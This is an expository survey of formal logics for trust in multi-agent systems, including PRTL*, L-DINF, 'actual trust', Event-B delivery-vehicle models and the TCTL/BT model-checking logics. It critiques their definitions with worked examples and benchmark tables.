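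The proof uses a known undecidable problem about machines that move at random. Such a machine reads a string of letters, and each letter sends it from its current state to another with certain probabilities. The problem is to decide whether any string gives the machine at least a given chance, say 0.8, of ending in an accepting state. Suppose an agent sees the letters but not the machine's state. After any string, her degree of belief that the machine is in an accepting state equals the probability that the string has put it there. So a program that could always tell whether her belief might ever reach 0.8 would solve the undecidable problem. Beliefs that depend on an unlimited history cause this difficulty even without trust.

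Huang and colleagues found three restricted versions of the logic that a program can check.

| Version | Main restrictions | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | formulas look only a fixed number of steps ahead; limited nesting of beliefs and trust | at least PSPACE-hard, at most exponential time |
| PRTL₁* | beliefs and trust of one agent only, without nesting and not inside a probability operator; a fixed number of belief and trust operators; no rules that make intentions depend on beliefs; a stability condition on the system | PSPACE-complete |
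| PQRTL₁* | only formulas of the form "whenever φ holds, there is a given probability that the truster will eventually be certain of φ, or trust the trustee completely for φ"; once φ is true it stays true | polynomial time |

BPRTL* suits a short game like Alice and Bob's. Checking it becomes computationally demanding as the number of steps grows, because the method stores what every agent observed at each step. If each step has ten possible combinations of observations, there are a million possible histories after six steps.

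The other two versions can handle questions about the indefinite future, but they lose much of what made PRTL* attractive. Neither allows Bob to decide according to his belief about Alice. In PQRTL₁*, trust must be complete, so a program can't check whether Alice's trust will reach 1/2. In PRTL₁*, the stability condition requires a statement about trust to stay true or stay false as long as the truster considers the same states possible, even if her probabilities for them change. In a repeated investment game, Alice's probability that Bob is an investor can fall from 1/2 to 1/5 while she still considers both kinds of Bob possible. "Alice's disposition trust is at least 0.4" could then go from true to false, which violates the condition.

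Huang and colleagues regard BPRTL* as the most practical basis for a model checker, but leave building one for future work. They also suggest letting agents forget, because people remember recent events better than old ones and checking becomes decidable if agents discard old enough memories.

Later researchers have built tools for related problems. In *Expectation vs. Reality*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024) added psychological games to PRISM-games, a program for verifying stochastic games. In a psychological game, what an agent wants can depend on beliefs, as when Bob would feel guilty for disappointing Alice. Their applications include human behaviour in traffic. *A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes (extended version)* (2024) gives a working model-checking procedure for beliefs, desires and preferences that needs only polynomial memory. It computes the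 situations an agent considers possible from a list of the agent's beliefs, so nobody has to write them all out. This makes checking more practical, but the procedure does not measure trust by probability.

To use PRTL*, somebody also has to supply numbers such as Alice's 3/4 and Bob's 0.7. Huang and colleagues hope that some of these could come from sensors that estimate people's trust in machines. Such sensors might help estimate Alice's expectations, but they would not reveal Bob's threshold.

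### Able, willing and still not allowed to act alone

A truster should consider both the stakes and the degree of trust when deciding what to let a trustee do. *A Trust Extension of L-DINF for Explainable Multi-Agent Decision Making*, presented by Costantini and Pitoni in June 2026, builds this decision into L-DINF, an existing logic for agents that work in groups and have beliefs, preferences and limited resources. The extension adds five levels of trust, from very low to very high, without assigning them probabilities.

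An evaluator assigns each agent a trust level. A separate policy authority sets an "autonomy" threshold and a "blocking" threshold for each action, which may vary with the circumstances. An agent at or above the autonomy threshold may act alone, and an agent at or below the blocking threshold may not act. An agent between the two must delegate the action to a more trusted agent.

In Costantini and Pitoni's example, a sensor raises an alarm about a computer, and the system concludes that an attacker has compromised it. A junior security analyst could disconnect the computer from the network. The evaluator trusts her at the medium level.

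| Requirement for disconnecting the computer | Threshold | Junior analyst (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting as intending it | medium or above | met |
| Counting as able to do it | medium or above | met |
| Not being blocked | above low | met |
| Acting alone | very high | not met |

The analyst is able and willing but has to delegate. A senior colleague, whose level is very high, may act alone and chooses the less disruptive measure, restricting the computer's network access. If the policy authority raised the blocking threshold from low to medium, the system would block the analyst altogether, even though her skills and wishes had not changed.

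Delegation is a sensible third option for an agent that is good but not good enough to act unsupervised, and Costantini and Pitoni connect it with AI agents that refer difficult decisions to people. The policy is also explicit, which lets the analyst find out whether she has to delegate because of her rating or because of the threshold.

The treatment of willingness is much less convincing. In PRTL*, trust is calculated from what the trustee can do and might intend. In the extended L-DINF, the evaluator supplies the level of trust from outside, and an agent by definition intends an action exactly when it is technically able to perform it and the evaluator trusts it enough. So a trusted analyst who can either disconnect the computer or leave it connected may count as intending to do both. The definition also implies that an intruder who is about to wipe the disk doesn't intend to, because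 the evaluator trusts him too little.

"Can do" has a similar problem, since it requires trust as well as technical ability and a suitable role. If the evaluator changed the analyst's rating to low, the analyst would no longer count as able to disconnect the computer, although she could still do it. The model records technical ability and preferences separately, so it would be easy to keep the useful part of the proposal by defining "can" and "intends" without trust and applying the thresholds only to the decision.

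Costantini and Pitoni don't specify a method of evaluation, so an evaluator could convert a probability from PRTL* into one of the five levels. But each evaluator gives an agent only one level at a time, so we can't tell from a medium rating whether the analyst sometimes disconnects the wrong computer or sometimes ignores alarms because she wants to go home.

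## Trust as knowledge that agents can and intend to deliver

Akintunde and colleagues think an agent's record, which evaluators usually start from, is a poor basis for giving a particular task to a particular AI agent. In their example, a delivery vehicle has as good a record as ever but won't get the parcel to the customer because its battery is low.

Akintunde and colleagues call trust based on past performance "typical" trust. They contrast it with "actual" trust, which depends on what an agent can do from the present state of the system. A truster has actual trust in a group for a task when she can verify that the group can accomplish the task and intends to. They designed the definition for teams of humans and AI agents and want a model checker to be able to apply it.

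The low battery is a good reason to check the battery, but gives little reason to ignore the record. Akintunde and colleagues accept that a record can help shorten a list of candidates. They also cite research on emergency evacuations, in which people overtrusted robots they had seen malfunction. Those people disregarded a bad record, so the finding seems to favour paying more attention to records.

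### Interpreted systems with intentions

The definition uses a kind of model called an interpreted system, which comes from a 1995 textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi. The modeller specifies four things for each agent:

- its local states, each of which contains all the information the agent has at some moment;
- its actions;
- its protocol, which lists the actions it may take in each local state;
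- its transition function, which determines its next local state from what everybody does.

The environment is an extra "agent" that stands for things like the weather or an unreliable phone line. A global state consists of one local state for each agent and one for the environment. An agent can't distinguish two global states if its own local state is the same in both. What each agent knows therefore follows from the local states and doesn't have to be specified separately.

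Suppose Mara is waiting for a parcel, and the vehicle's battery is either full or low. With a full battery, the vehicle can deliver the parcel in one step by driving, but with a low battery it will stop on the way. If Mara's app shows the battery level, her local state differs between the two cases; otherwise, she can't tell them apart.

Akintunde and colleagues add a set of intentions for each agent, which is a publicly declared list of statements that the agent intends to make true. The list stays the same in every state and whatever strategies anyone follows. It is also independent of ability, so a vehicle with a flat battery can still intend to deliver. No list may contain both a statement and its denial, but a list may contain statements that cannot all be true together, such as "at Mara's by nine", "at Tom's by nine" and "not at both by nine".

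### The definition, clause by clause

The formula Tᵢ(Γ, φ) means that agent i trusts the group Γ to bring about φ. It is true in a state q when the following conditions hold for every state q′ that i can't distinguish from q:

- Γ has a joint strategy that offers it some joint action in q′.
- If Γ takes that action, φ is true in the next state, whatever the other agents and the environment do.
- φ fits the intentions of Γ's members.

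Requiring something in every state that i can't distinguish from the real one amounts to requiring that i knows it. The conditions on strategy and outcome together make up the formula ⟪Γ⟫Xφ of alternating-time temporal logic. The condition on intentions doesn't depend on q′ at all, because the lists never change. So the definition comes down to this, where Kᵢ means "i knows that":

Tᵢ(Γ, φ) = Kᵢ⟪Γ⟫Xφ ∧ (φ fits the intentions of every member of Γ)

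If the vehicle lists "parcel delivered" among its intentions, Mara's trust depends on the battery and on her app.

| Battery | App shows the battery level | App doesn't show it |
|---|---|---|
| full | trust | no trust |
| low | no trust | no trust |

In the top right cell, the vehicle is able and willing, but Mara doesn't trust it because she can't rule out a low battery. If a record showed that the battery had been full on 97 of the last 100 mornings, she could sensibly rely on the vehicle, but actual trust doesn't depend on such records.

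Since trust here is knowledge, it can't be misplaced. If Mara trusts the vehicle to deliver, it is able to. People who follow a malfunctioning robot don't trust it under this definition, however confident they are. The definition is therefore better understood as a standard for when a truster has verified that an agent is trustworthy. It is reasonable to want such verification before deployment, but the definition can't describe the overtrust that worries Akintunde and colleagues. Replacing Kᵢ with the belief operator would allow for it.

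Mara can still be disappointed. Suppose she knows the battery is full, and the vehicle's protocol allows it either to drive or to wait. The model does not connect the vehicle's list of intentions to its protocol or transition function, so nothing in the model makes it drive. Actual trust also needs the assumption that an agent which intends a result and can secure it will do so.

Akintunde and colleagues also want a trustee to have enough information to foresee the results of its actions, but their definition doesn't require this. Suppose Tom is facing the two doors again and has announced that he intends to win. In each state that Mara considers possible, opening one of the doors wins, so she has actual trust in Tom to win, even though he can only guess. They acknowledge that their definition requires knowledge only that a strategy exists, and they leave the stronger requirement for later.

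### Willingness as part of the input

A program that applies this definition works out what the vehicle can do by checking where the possible actions lead. To find out whether the vehicle is willing, it only has to check whether "parcel delivered" is on the list that the modeller supplied.

Akintunde and colleagues criticise theories like Castelfranchi and Falcone's because the true intentions of AI systems are hard to determine. They call this an open problem, and public declarations don't solve it. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, explicitly treat public commitments as a proxy for intentions. They argue that full access to an agent's intentions would conflict with privacy and with the engineering principle that a program should hide its internal workings from other programs.

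That is a fair reason to use a proxy, but the proxy can be wrong. Ines promised a lift only to end a call, yet the promise would go on her list and the program would report that she is willing. Mara's best protection would be to remember how often Ines has broken such promises, but actual trust leaves out that kind of evidence.

Akintunde and colleagues also say that trust can be adjusted as the situation changes. In their model, ability and the truster's knowledge can change, but willingness cannot. Even if the vehicle accepts a more urgent job at ten o'clock, Mara's parcel is still on its list at eleven. To represent a change in willingness, a modeller would have to let intentions vary from state to state.

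### The indifferent vehicle

Akintunde and colleagues published two versions of the condition on intentions, both about the overlap between φ and all the group members' lists. In the longer paper, the overlap must be "nonempty and consistent". *Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems* (Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2024), a three-page account of the same proposal, requires only that it be consistent. Both papers explain the condition in words as φ being consistent with each agent's intentions.

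Suppose three vehicles with full batteries are parked near Mara's parcel. Any of them could deliver it and be back at the depot by six.

| What the vehicle lists | Is "parcel delivered" on the list? | Is delivery consistent with the list? |
|---|---|---|
| parcel delivered | yes | yes |
| back at the depot by six | no | yes |
| parcel not delivered | no | no |

The vehicle whose only goal is to be back by six has no plan to deliver the parcel or to avoid delivering it. If consistency is enough for trust, Mara still trusts it to deliver, along with every other idle vehicle in town that could reach her and has no goal that conflicts with the job. The non-empty version is better because it avoids this result.

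The shorter paper's formula is even weaker than its explanation in words. An empty set contains no contradiction, so an empty overlap is consistent. Taken literally, the formula holds even for the vehicle that intends not to deliver. Akintunde and colleagues clearly don't mean this, since one of their proofs treats an empty overlap as a failure.

The non-empty version is sensitive to wording, though. A vehicle's list might contain only the statement "parcel delivered and back at the depot by six". "Parcel delivered" isn't on that list, so Mara wouldn't trust the vehicle to deliver. Counting whatever follows logically from the list would fix this.

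### When a new member joins the group

In alternating-time temporal logic, a group never loses abilities by gaining a member. If agents 1 and 2 can secure φ whatever agent 3 does, all three can secure it together, because agents 1 and 2 can act as before and agent 3 can do anything.

Actual trust is different. Akintunde and colleagues prove that trust in a group doesn't imply trust in a larger group that contains it, a property they call non-monotonicity. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 can secure φ together and that agent 1 knows this. The three agents have these intentions:

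- agent 1: φ and ψ
- agent 2: φ
- agent 3: ¬φ

Agents 1 and 2 both list φ, so agent 1 trusts the pair to bring it about. Nothing is on all three agents' lists, so agent 1 doesn't trust the group of three to do so. This one example is enough to prove the result.

Akintunde and colleagues present this as a strength, because a definition without intentions would extend trust to groups whose members disagree. But the example also fits a case where the disagreement is harmless. Suppose two removal men can carry Mara's sofa upstairs and intend to. A third man joins the crew, and he would rather leave it on the pavement. He can't stop them, because the pair's ability to get the sofa upstairs already allows for anything he might do. Mara will get her sofa upstairs either way, so it is odd for her to stop trusting the crew.

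In the non-empty version, she would lose her trust if a new colleague merely had no opinion about the sofa. By that standard, nobody could trust a delivery company with a parcel unless its accountant also intended the parcel to be delivered.

Opposition does matter when the group needs the person who objects. If the sofa takes three people to lift and one of them refuses, Mara shouldn't trust the crew. Under a better definition, i trusts Γ when Γ has a subgroup that i knows can secure φ and whose members all intend φ. Mara would then trust the crew with the sofa that takes two people to lift but not with the one that takes three, and adding members would never destroy trust.

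The drawback is that trusting a group would no longer imply that the whole group supports the task, which might matter to a truster who expected to need the other members later. The revised definition also doesn't ensure that the willing members choose the same plan, which was the problem for the two drivers on the narrow lane.

### The bit transmission problem

Akintunde and colleagues illustrate their definition with a standard problem about unreliable communication, in which a sender wants a receiver to learn the value of a bit (0 or 1). Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, describe a line between the two that can lose messages in either direction. The sender therefore sends the bit every round until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver starts sending acknowledgements the round after it receives the bit, and never stops.

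The sender's local state records the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived. The receiver's local state is either the bit or ε, which means that it has received nothing. This gives six global states, three for each value of the bit. If the bit is 0, they are:

- (0, ε): the receiver has nothing;
- (0, 0): the receiver has the bit, but the sender has no acknowledgement;
- (0-ack, 0): the sender has its acknowledgement.

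The task is for the sender to have its acknowledgement, and every agent has this as an intention. Akintunde and colleagues claim that in the initial state (0, ε), the sender trusts the receiver to achieve this in the next step. They argue that the only state the sender considers possible is (0, 0), where the receiver has the bit and can acknowledge it.

But the sender's local state is 0 in both (0, ε) and (0, 0), so the sender can't tell them apart. It can't rule out (0, ε), the actual state, because Akintunde and colleagues specify that every state is indistinguishable from itself. So the receiver would need a way to secure the acknowledgement from (0, ε) in a single step. It has none, because the bit has to arrive in one round before the receiver can acknowledge it in another. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2023) also models delivery and acknowledgement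 as separate steps, either of which can fail.

The table gives the results when the line is perfectly reliable.

| Actual state | States the sender can't rule out | Can the receiver secure the acknowledgement by the next step? | Does the sender trust the receiver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, ε) | (0, ε) and (0, 0) | no | no |
| (0, 0) | (0, ε) and (0, 0) | yes | no |
| (0-ack, 0) | (0-ack, 0) | yes, it has already arrived | yes |

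The claimed trust therefore doesn't hold. The sender trusts the receiver only after the acknowledgement has arrived, when the sender no longer needs that trust. A receiver that acknowledged the bit before getting it could succeed in one step if the sender sent the bit at the same moment, but the standard protocol doesn't allow this, and the acknowledgement would be worthless.

Allowing two steps solves the problem on a reliable line. The sender keeps sending, so the bit arrives in the first round and the acknowledgement in the second. Akintunde and colleagues say their approach can handle strategies with several steps, but leave the details for future work.

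On an unreliable line, no number of steps is enough to satisfy the definition, because it requires success whatever the environment does, and the environment might lose every message. Yet if each message gets through with probability 0.9, the chance that the sender has received its acknowledgement is 0.81 after two rounds, 0.972 after three and 0.9963 after four. A truster who wants to rely on such a line needs a probabilistic measure like those in PRTL*.

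The example also shows how little the lists of intentions affect behaviour. Akintunde and colleagues consider a line that blocks every acknowledgement, and correctly conclude that the sender can't trust the receiver. But the environment still "intends" the acknowledgements to arrive, because that is on its list.

*The bit transmission problem revisited* takes a more informative approach to agents that may not cooperate. It analyses variants of the problem in which an agent fails to do something it should, or does something it shouldn't, and one in which a controller enforces the rules. An uncooperative agent behaves differently in the model, so a program can compute the consequences of its lack of cooperation.

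### Building trust in layers with Event-B

Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah had already modelled actual trust in 2023 using Event-B, a method for designing systems whose properties engineers can prove. An Event-B model contains variables and events that change them. Each event has guards, conditions that must hold before it can occur. The modeller also states invariants, conditions that must always hold. Rodin, the software for Event-B, generates small theorems called proof obligations and automatically proves as many as it can. For example, a proof obligation may state that a particular event never makes a particular invariant false.

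Modellers start with a simple model and add detail in steps called refinements, proving that each new version respects the previous one. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah use three levels:

- "Strategic" trust requires only that the trustees are able to do the task.
- "Epistemic" trust adds that the truster knows about their abilities.
- "Commitment" trust adds that they are committed to doing the task for this truster.

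These levels are meant to let a user check trust while a system is running. Engineers can establish before deployment that a vehicle is generally safe, but whether it can deliver five kilos of groceries this morning depends on its current battery and load.

In the model, a table lists which groups of trustees can do which tasks, whereas alternating-time temporal logic derives ability from actions and their effects. Another table lists whom each truster knows about, and commitment is set to true or false. The modeller therefore has to supply both competence and willingness.

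Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah report that Rodin automatically proved that the event of coming to trust somebody preserves two invariants, one of which is that no agent trusts itself. This invariant holds trivially because the model divides agents into trusters and trustees with no overlap. It differs from the definition by Akintunde and colleagues, which allows agents to trust themselves.

The other invariant is supposed to prevent "trust deadlock" by ensuring that every truster can always find somebody able to do each task. In the basic model, however, the formula requires only that at least one trustee exists, even if that trustee can't do anything. The refined formula includes ability, knowledge and commitment, but it requires every truster to already trust somebody for every task, so it would be false in any system that starts with trusters and tasks but no trust.

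The commitment level has a more serious problem. A truster can come to trust a trustee only if the model has recorded the trustee's commitment, but the model records commitments only for trust relationships that already exist. As published, the model therefore doesn't allow new trust relationships to form.

### What exists and what is still a plan

Altamimi, Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2025), in *Formal Modeling of Trust in AI-Driven Autonomous Delivery Vehicles*, developed the approach into a much larger Event-B model. A dispatcher assigns tasks to vehicles, which can be available, ready, delivering or returning. The model has six levels, and one of its invariants is that a task starts only if the dispatcher has assigned it to a trusted vehicle.

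According to their results table, Rodin generated 131 proof obligations and proved 117 automatically, and the researchers proved 13 by hand. The table doesn't account for the remaining one, and the abstract gives the total as 93. Either total means far more proof work than in the 2023 paper.

But a system can satisfy its proved invariants without doing anything. The event in which a dispatcher comes to trust a vehicle can never occur, because two of its guards conflict. One requires that the dispatcher not yet trust any vehicle, and the other requires that the model already contain a commitment from this vehicle. As in 2023, the model stores commitments only for existing trust relationships, so a recorded commitment implies that the dispatcher already trusts a vehicle.

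The event can therefore never occur in the model as published. Vehicles start out untrusted, this event is their only way to become trusted, and only trusted vehicles get tasks. No vehicle ever starts a task or delivers anything, so the invariant that only trusted vehicles start tasks is trivially true. Rodin also has tools for running a model step by step, and testing whether any vehicle ever gets a task should reveal the problem. Changing the model to store commitments before trust exists would probably fix it.

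The test of ability is also too weak. When the dispatcher assigns a task, the guard only requires the vehicle to have at least one of the capabilities the task needs. If a parcel requires a range of twenty kilometres and room for five kilos, a vehicle with enough range but room for only two kilos passes. One of the invariants correctly requires the vehicle to have all the capabilities the task needs.

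Altamimi and colleagues describe commitment as covering both availability and willingness. A vehicle may lack commitment because it is busy, has broken down or doesn't have enough time. These reasons all concern skill or opportunity, so they belong under ability. If a delivery vehicle accepts every job it can do, willingness may add nothing to ability. But when an AI agent might pursue some other goal, a true-or-false value entered by the modeller is little evidence that the agent is willing.

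Altamimi and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They haven't tested the model with real vehicles, and they assume perfect communication, ignore malicious agents, and treat trust as all or nothing. They also leave to future work tasks that need several vehicles, so the model doesn't yet cover trust in groups, which is central to the definition by Akintunde and colleagues.

That definition itself has no reported implementation. Akintunde and colleagues say that MCMAS, an existing model checker for multi-agent systems, could check actual trust, and they plan to use it to evaluate their approach. This looks feasible for one-step tasks, because a program only has to find a suitable joint action in each state the truster considers possible and then look up the intentions. The bit transmission problem would be a natural place to start, since Raimondi and Lomuscio (2004), in *Automatic verification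 of deontic interpreted systems by model checking via OBDD's*, ran a model checker on a version with faults. A run on the 2024 example should show that the sender doesn't trust the receiver at the start.

Akintunde and colleagues also plan to add degrees of trust. They suggest a truster might trust a group more if the group can finish in one step than if it needs several. But the number of steps measures speed, and a slow vehicle that always arrives may deserve more trust than a fast one that sometimes doesn't.

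Some later work takes history into account again. Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, argues that verification should check how trust changes in response to evidence, for example whether it falls after failures and recovers after good performance. She sketches a logic for stating such requirements and applies it to traffic at an intersection, but describes the example as an illustration, not a working system.

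## Logics that take trust as a basic relation

Most of the logics described so far define trust in terms of something else, such as belief, ability and intention. Leturc and Bonnet contrast them with logics in which trust is its own operator, like their operator for trust in sincerity. They argue that definitions based on goals don't suit trust in what people say. Suppose Mara asks Ines whether the motorway is closed, and Ines is about to tell her that it is. By the 2010 definition, Mara can trust Ines to convince her of this only if Mara has the goal of believing that the motorway is closed. Mara doesn't have that goal, because she only wants to know whether it is closed.

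### Trust as a connection between two agents

The basic operator in *Trust as Dependence* (Singh, 2011) covers actions. Munindar Singh wanted to let software designers describe a system by who relies on whom, without describing each agent's internal workings. He objects that theories like Castelfranchi and Falcone's assume that agents have more detailed beliefs and plans than they may have in practice.

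Singh's formula T(i, j, r, u) means that i trusts j to bring about u if r is true. For example, a customer may trust a merchant to deliver if she pays. For each moment, pair of agents i and j, and condition r, the model directly specifies which results i trusts j to bring about. The formula is true when u is one of those results.

Such a list could contain anything, so Singh proposes postulates to constrain it. Here are four of them, leaving out the agents' names where they don't change:

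- **Completion:** u → ¬T(r, u). Once a barista has handed over the coffee, the customer no longer trusts her to hand it over.
- **Activation:** (T(r ∧ s, u) ∧ r) → T(s, u). When part of the condition comes true, trust remains on the rest. A customer who trusts the barista to serve him if he pays a dollar trusts her to serve him without further conditions once he has paid.
- **Partition:** (T(r, u ∧ v) ∧ ¬u) → T(r, u). A customer who trusts a merchant to send both the goods and a warranty trusts him to send the goods, unless he already has.
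- **Trustee's team:** T(i, j, r, u) → T(i, {j, k}, r, u). Someone who trusts the local postman to deliver her mail can trust the post office to deliver it.

The last postulate can fail for actual trust, because a group can lose trust by gaining a member. For instance, you may trust a friend to take your side in a dispute, but not if the dispute is with his employer. Singh intends the postulate only for teams that have resolved their conflicts.

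Other postulates connect trust with commitments, which Singh treats as a separate basic relation. Under one postulate, if j is committed to i to bring something about, then i trusts j to do it. Another is the converse, that if i trusts j to do something, then j is committed to i to do it. A designer who adopted both would make trust and commitment coincide, so people would trust a mechanic to do a repair exactly when the mechanic had committed to them to do it. Singh expects some postulates to apply only in particular settings. He also describes misplaced trust, where the trustee doesn't do what the truster expected but may never have committed to anything.

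Singh applies the theory to car insurance claims at AGFIL, an Irish insurer. A driver who has had an accident can choose among many AGFIL-approved mechanics, but he still has to pick one he trusts, because he can't tell from the commitments how well the repair will turn out. Singh suggests that designers first work out who needs to trust whom, and then add contracts to support that trust.

### Trust as a relation between states

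A model checker needs a more definite way to determine who trusts whom. Nagat Drawel, Jamal Bentahar and others at Concordia University in Montreal developed one. The thesis *Model Checking Trust-based Multi-Agent Systems* describes the aim as a relation that captures the intuition of trust and is easy to compute. The relation leaves out beliefs, ability and willingness.

The resulting logics, including trust computation tree logic (TCTL), add trust to computation tree logic (CTL), a standard language for systems whose future can branch. In CTL, EXφ means that φ is true in some possible next state, AXφ that φ is true in every possible next state, and EFφ that φ is eventually true in some possible future.

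The model is an interpreted system in which each agent's local state also contains a value for every other agent. Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of group and propagated trust in multi-agent systems*, define a state s′ as trust-accessible from s, for truster i and trustee j, when:

- the system can get from s to s′;
- i's value for j is the same in both states.

Roughly, i trusts j to bring about φ when φ is true in all the trust-accessible states other than the present one. Laarej (2020), in *Automatic Transformation-Based Model Checking of Multi-agent Systems*, gives two versions with a condition ψ:

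- *Preconditional* trust requires that ψ is true now and φ is not, that at least one other state is trust-accessible, and that φ is true in all of them.
- *Conditional* trust requires that ψ is true in at least one other trust-accessible state, and that φ is true in every such state where ψ is true.

If ψ is "Mara has asked for a lift", Mara can have conditional trust in Ines before she asks, but she can have preconditional trust only after she has asked.

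Suppose Mara has asked, and her value for Ines is now 3. The system can move to a state where Mara is at the airport or to one where she is stuck at home. The table shows whether she has preconditional trust in Ines to get her to the airport.

| Mara's value for Ines at the airport | Her value for Ines at home | Trust-accessible states | Trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | both | no |
| 3 | 1 | airport | yes |
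| 4 | 1 | neither | no |

In the second row, Mara counts as trusting Ines however likely Ines is to let her down. Mara would think less of Ines after missing her flight, and lowering the value, which seems a natural way to model this, makes the bad outcome inaccessible. In the third row, Mara would also think better of Ines after a successful trip, and this change is enough that she no longer counts as trusting Ines. The values are labels rather than scores, so the results would be the same if Mara's present value and every 3 in the table were 0. Laarej explains the accessible states as those in which the truster expects the trustee to be trustworthy, so a modeller has to settle that expectation when choosing the values.

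The definition also doesn't require Ines to do anything. If Mara takes the night bus and her value for Ines stays at 3, the formula "Mara trusts Ines to get her to the airport" can be true while Ines is asleep.

### Trusting through other people

A patient may trust her physician's trust in a radiologist who recommends a biopsy. TCTL can't represent this properly, because it follows Singh's completion postulate and counts trust in φ as active only while φ is false. The patient could therefore trust the physician's trust in the radiologist only if the physician didn't yet trust the radiologist.

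Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues, in *Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems*, found a related paradox. In TCTL, if Mara trusts Ines to get her to the airport, she also trusts Ines to bring it about that Mara doesn't trust Ines to get her there. Their new logic, BT (for branching trust), doesn't require φ to be false. As a result, everyone in BT trusts everyone else to bring about logical truths, such as that it will either rain or not rain. That seems a small drawback, given that BT can express trust in another agent's trust.

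BT also has three new kinds of trust:

- *Everyone trust* means that each member of a group trusts the trustee.
- *Distributed trust* combines the members' views. If one physician trusts the radiologist about φ, and another trusts her about "if φ then ψ", they trust her together about ψ, even if neither does alone.
- *Propagated trust* runs along a chain. If the patient trusts the physician's trust in the radiologist, she has propagated trust in the radiologist through the physician.

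Leturc and Bonnet showed that trust in sincerity doesn't pass along a chain. BT is compatible with that result because the patient gets only propagated trust in the radiologist, which is distinct from direct trust.

Distributed trust uses only the states that are accessible for every member of the group. Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki (2022), in *Quantitative Group Trust*, point out that there may be no such state. "φ is true in every accessible state" is then trivially true, so the group trusts the radiologist about everything, including contradictions. The paper prevents this by requiring at least one such state.

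They also introduce degrees of trust, which Drawel, Bentahar and Qu had added to TCTL in *Computationally Grounded Quantitative Trust with Time*. The degree is the fraction of accessible states where φ is true. If Mara is at the airport in three of the four accessible states, her trust in Ines is 0.75.

This is easy to compute but depends on how finely the modeller divides the possibilities. Suppose Mara is at the airport in one accessible state and at home in the other, so her trust is 1/2. If the modeller splits the second state into "Ines overslept" and "Ines's car wouldn't start", her trust falls to 1/3, although nothing about Ines has changed. Assigning probabilities to the states would avoid this, because the two new states would share the probability of the old one.

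### Translation into ordinary temporal logic

Programmers have spent decades improving model checkers for CTL. Drawel and colleagues therefore translate BT into CTL and give the result to one of these checkers, NuSMV. The translation has four steps:

1. For each trust link from a state s to a state s′, add a new state between them, with one transition from s to the new state and another from there to s′.
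2. Label the new state χ, to mark it as artificial, and αᵢⱼ, to record that the link is for i's trust in j.
3. Replace T(i, j, φ) with AX(αᵢⱼ → AXφ). This says that φ is true at the far end of every such link.
4. Add "and not χ" to the ordinary temporal formulas, so that EXφ becomes EX(φ ∧ ¬χ). These formulas then ignore the artificial states.

The second row of Mara's table has one trust link, so the translation adds one state and two transitions. An earlier translation, from 2018, added trust links without marking them, so a checker could treat a link as a real step and report that Mara might be at the airport in the next state, even though getting there takes several steps.

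The translated model is less than three times the size of the original, and the length of the translated formula is proportional to that of the original. Checking therefore takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula. If the model is given as a compact description of each agent's program, checking is PSPACE-complete. Both results are the same as for CTL without trust. By contrast, no program can check every formula of PRTL*. Deciding whether a BT formula is satisfiable takes exponential time in the worst case, as it does in CTL.

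### How large a system can a program check?

Drawel and colleagues tested BT on an ordering protocol for buyers and sellers. Laarej used the AGFIL insurance case to compare translating a trust logic with using MCMAS-T, a version of the model checker MCMAS that handles trust directly.

| Case | Agents | States | Time by translation | Time with MCMAS-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 7 | 42 | 0.02 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
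| Insurance | 42 | 9.74 million | 210 seconds | 3,334 seconds |
| Insurance | 49 | 130 million | 390 seconds | crashed |
| Insurance | 63 | 2.52 × 10¹⁵ | 792 seconds | no result |
| Ordering | 33 | 244 million | 0.41 seconds | not compared |
| Ordering | 66 | 2.38 × 10¹⁵ | 1,841 seconds | not compared |

The largest ordering model needed about 2.4 gigabytes of memory, which an ordinary desktop computer can supply. In the insurance case with 42 agents, translation was about sixteen times faster than MCMAS-T.

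The largest state counts are less impressive than they look. The ordering protocol has 5 states with three agents and 5²² states with 66, which is what 22 independent copies of the three-agent protocol would produce. Independent copies are much easier to check than 66 agents who all affect one another. In the insurance case, every seven extra agents multiplied the number of states by 11 to 14, up to 49 agents. Going from 49 to 56 agents multiplied it by about 35,000, but the checking time rose only from 390 to 540 seconds. That jump needs an explanation before anyone relies on the last figures, but it doesn't affect the comparison at 42 agents.

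One formula the program checked for the ordering protocol was EF Eₜ(group, seller, EF goods delivered), where Eₜ stands for everyone trust. It means that in some possible future, everyone in the group trusts the seller to make delivery possible. A seller who might deliver but usually doesn't could satisfy this formula, but a buyer would rather know that delivery happens in every possible future.

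### Adding commitments

*Model checking combined trust and commitments in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) returns to Singh's connection between trust and commitments and adds algorithms for checking it. Its logic has operators for trust, for commitments and for fulfilling them, so one formula can cover both Ines's promise and Mara's trust. The algorithms extend MCMAS instead of translating into CTL. Checking still takes polynomial time for a model written out in full and is PSPACE-complete for one described compactly. The paper also reports tests on an industrial case study.

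With commitments in the model, Mara can tell a broken promise from a hope that Ines never encouraged. But commitments alone don't distinguish between Ines breaking her promise because her car won't start and breaking it because she decides to stay in bed.

### Where do the values come from?

The basic relation doesn't separate these two cases either. In the first row of Mara's table, a program can report that she doesn't trust Ines and show her the state in which she is stuck at home, but she can't learn from it whether to arrange driving lessons or offer petrol money. Bentahar and colleagues say that their logic leaves out the trustee's ability, which they plan to add later.

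A modeller could include facts such as "Ines is able to drive" and "Ines intends to drive" and ask about trust in each. Singh has this kind of flexibility in mind when he says that people can trust someone to have a capability, to use good judgement or to intend to help. One set of rules then covers all these kinds of trust, which is an advantage over writing a new definition for each. But the modeller still has to define when Ines counts as able or as intending to drive, which the two-part analyses try to do.

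Akintunde and colleagues object that the Concordia logics take trust relations as given, whereas a program should work out whom to trust. The reply is correct that a program does compute these relations from the agents' stored values and the possible transitions, but those values still need a source.

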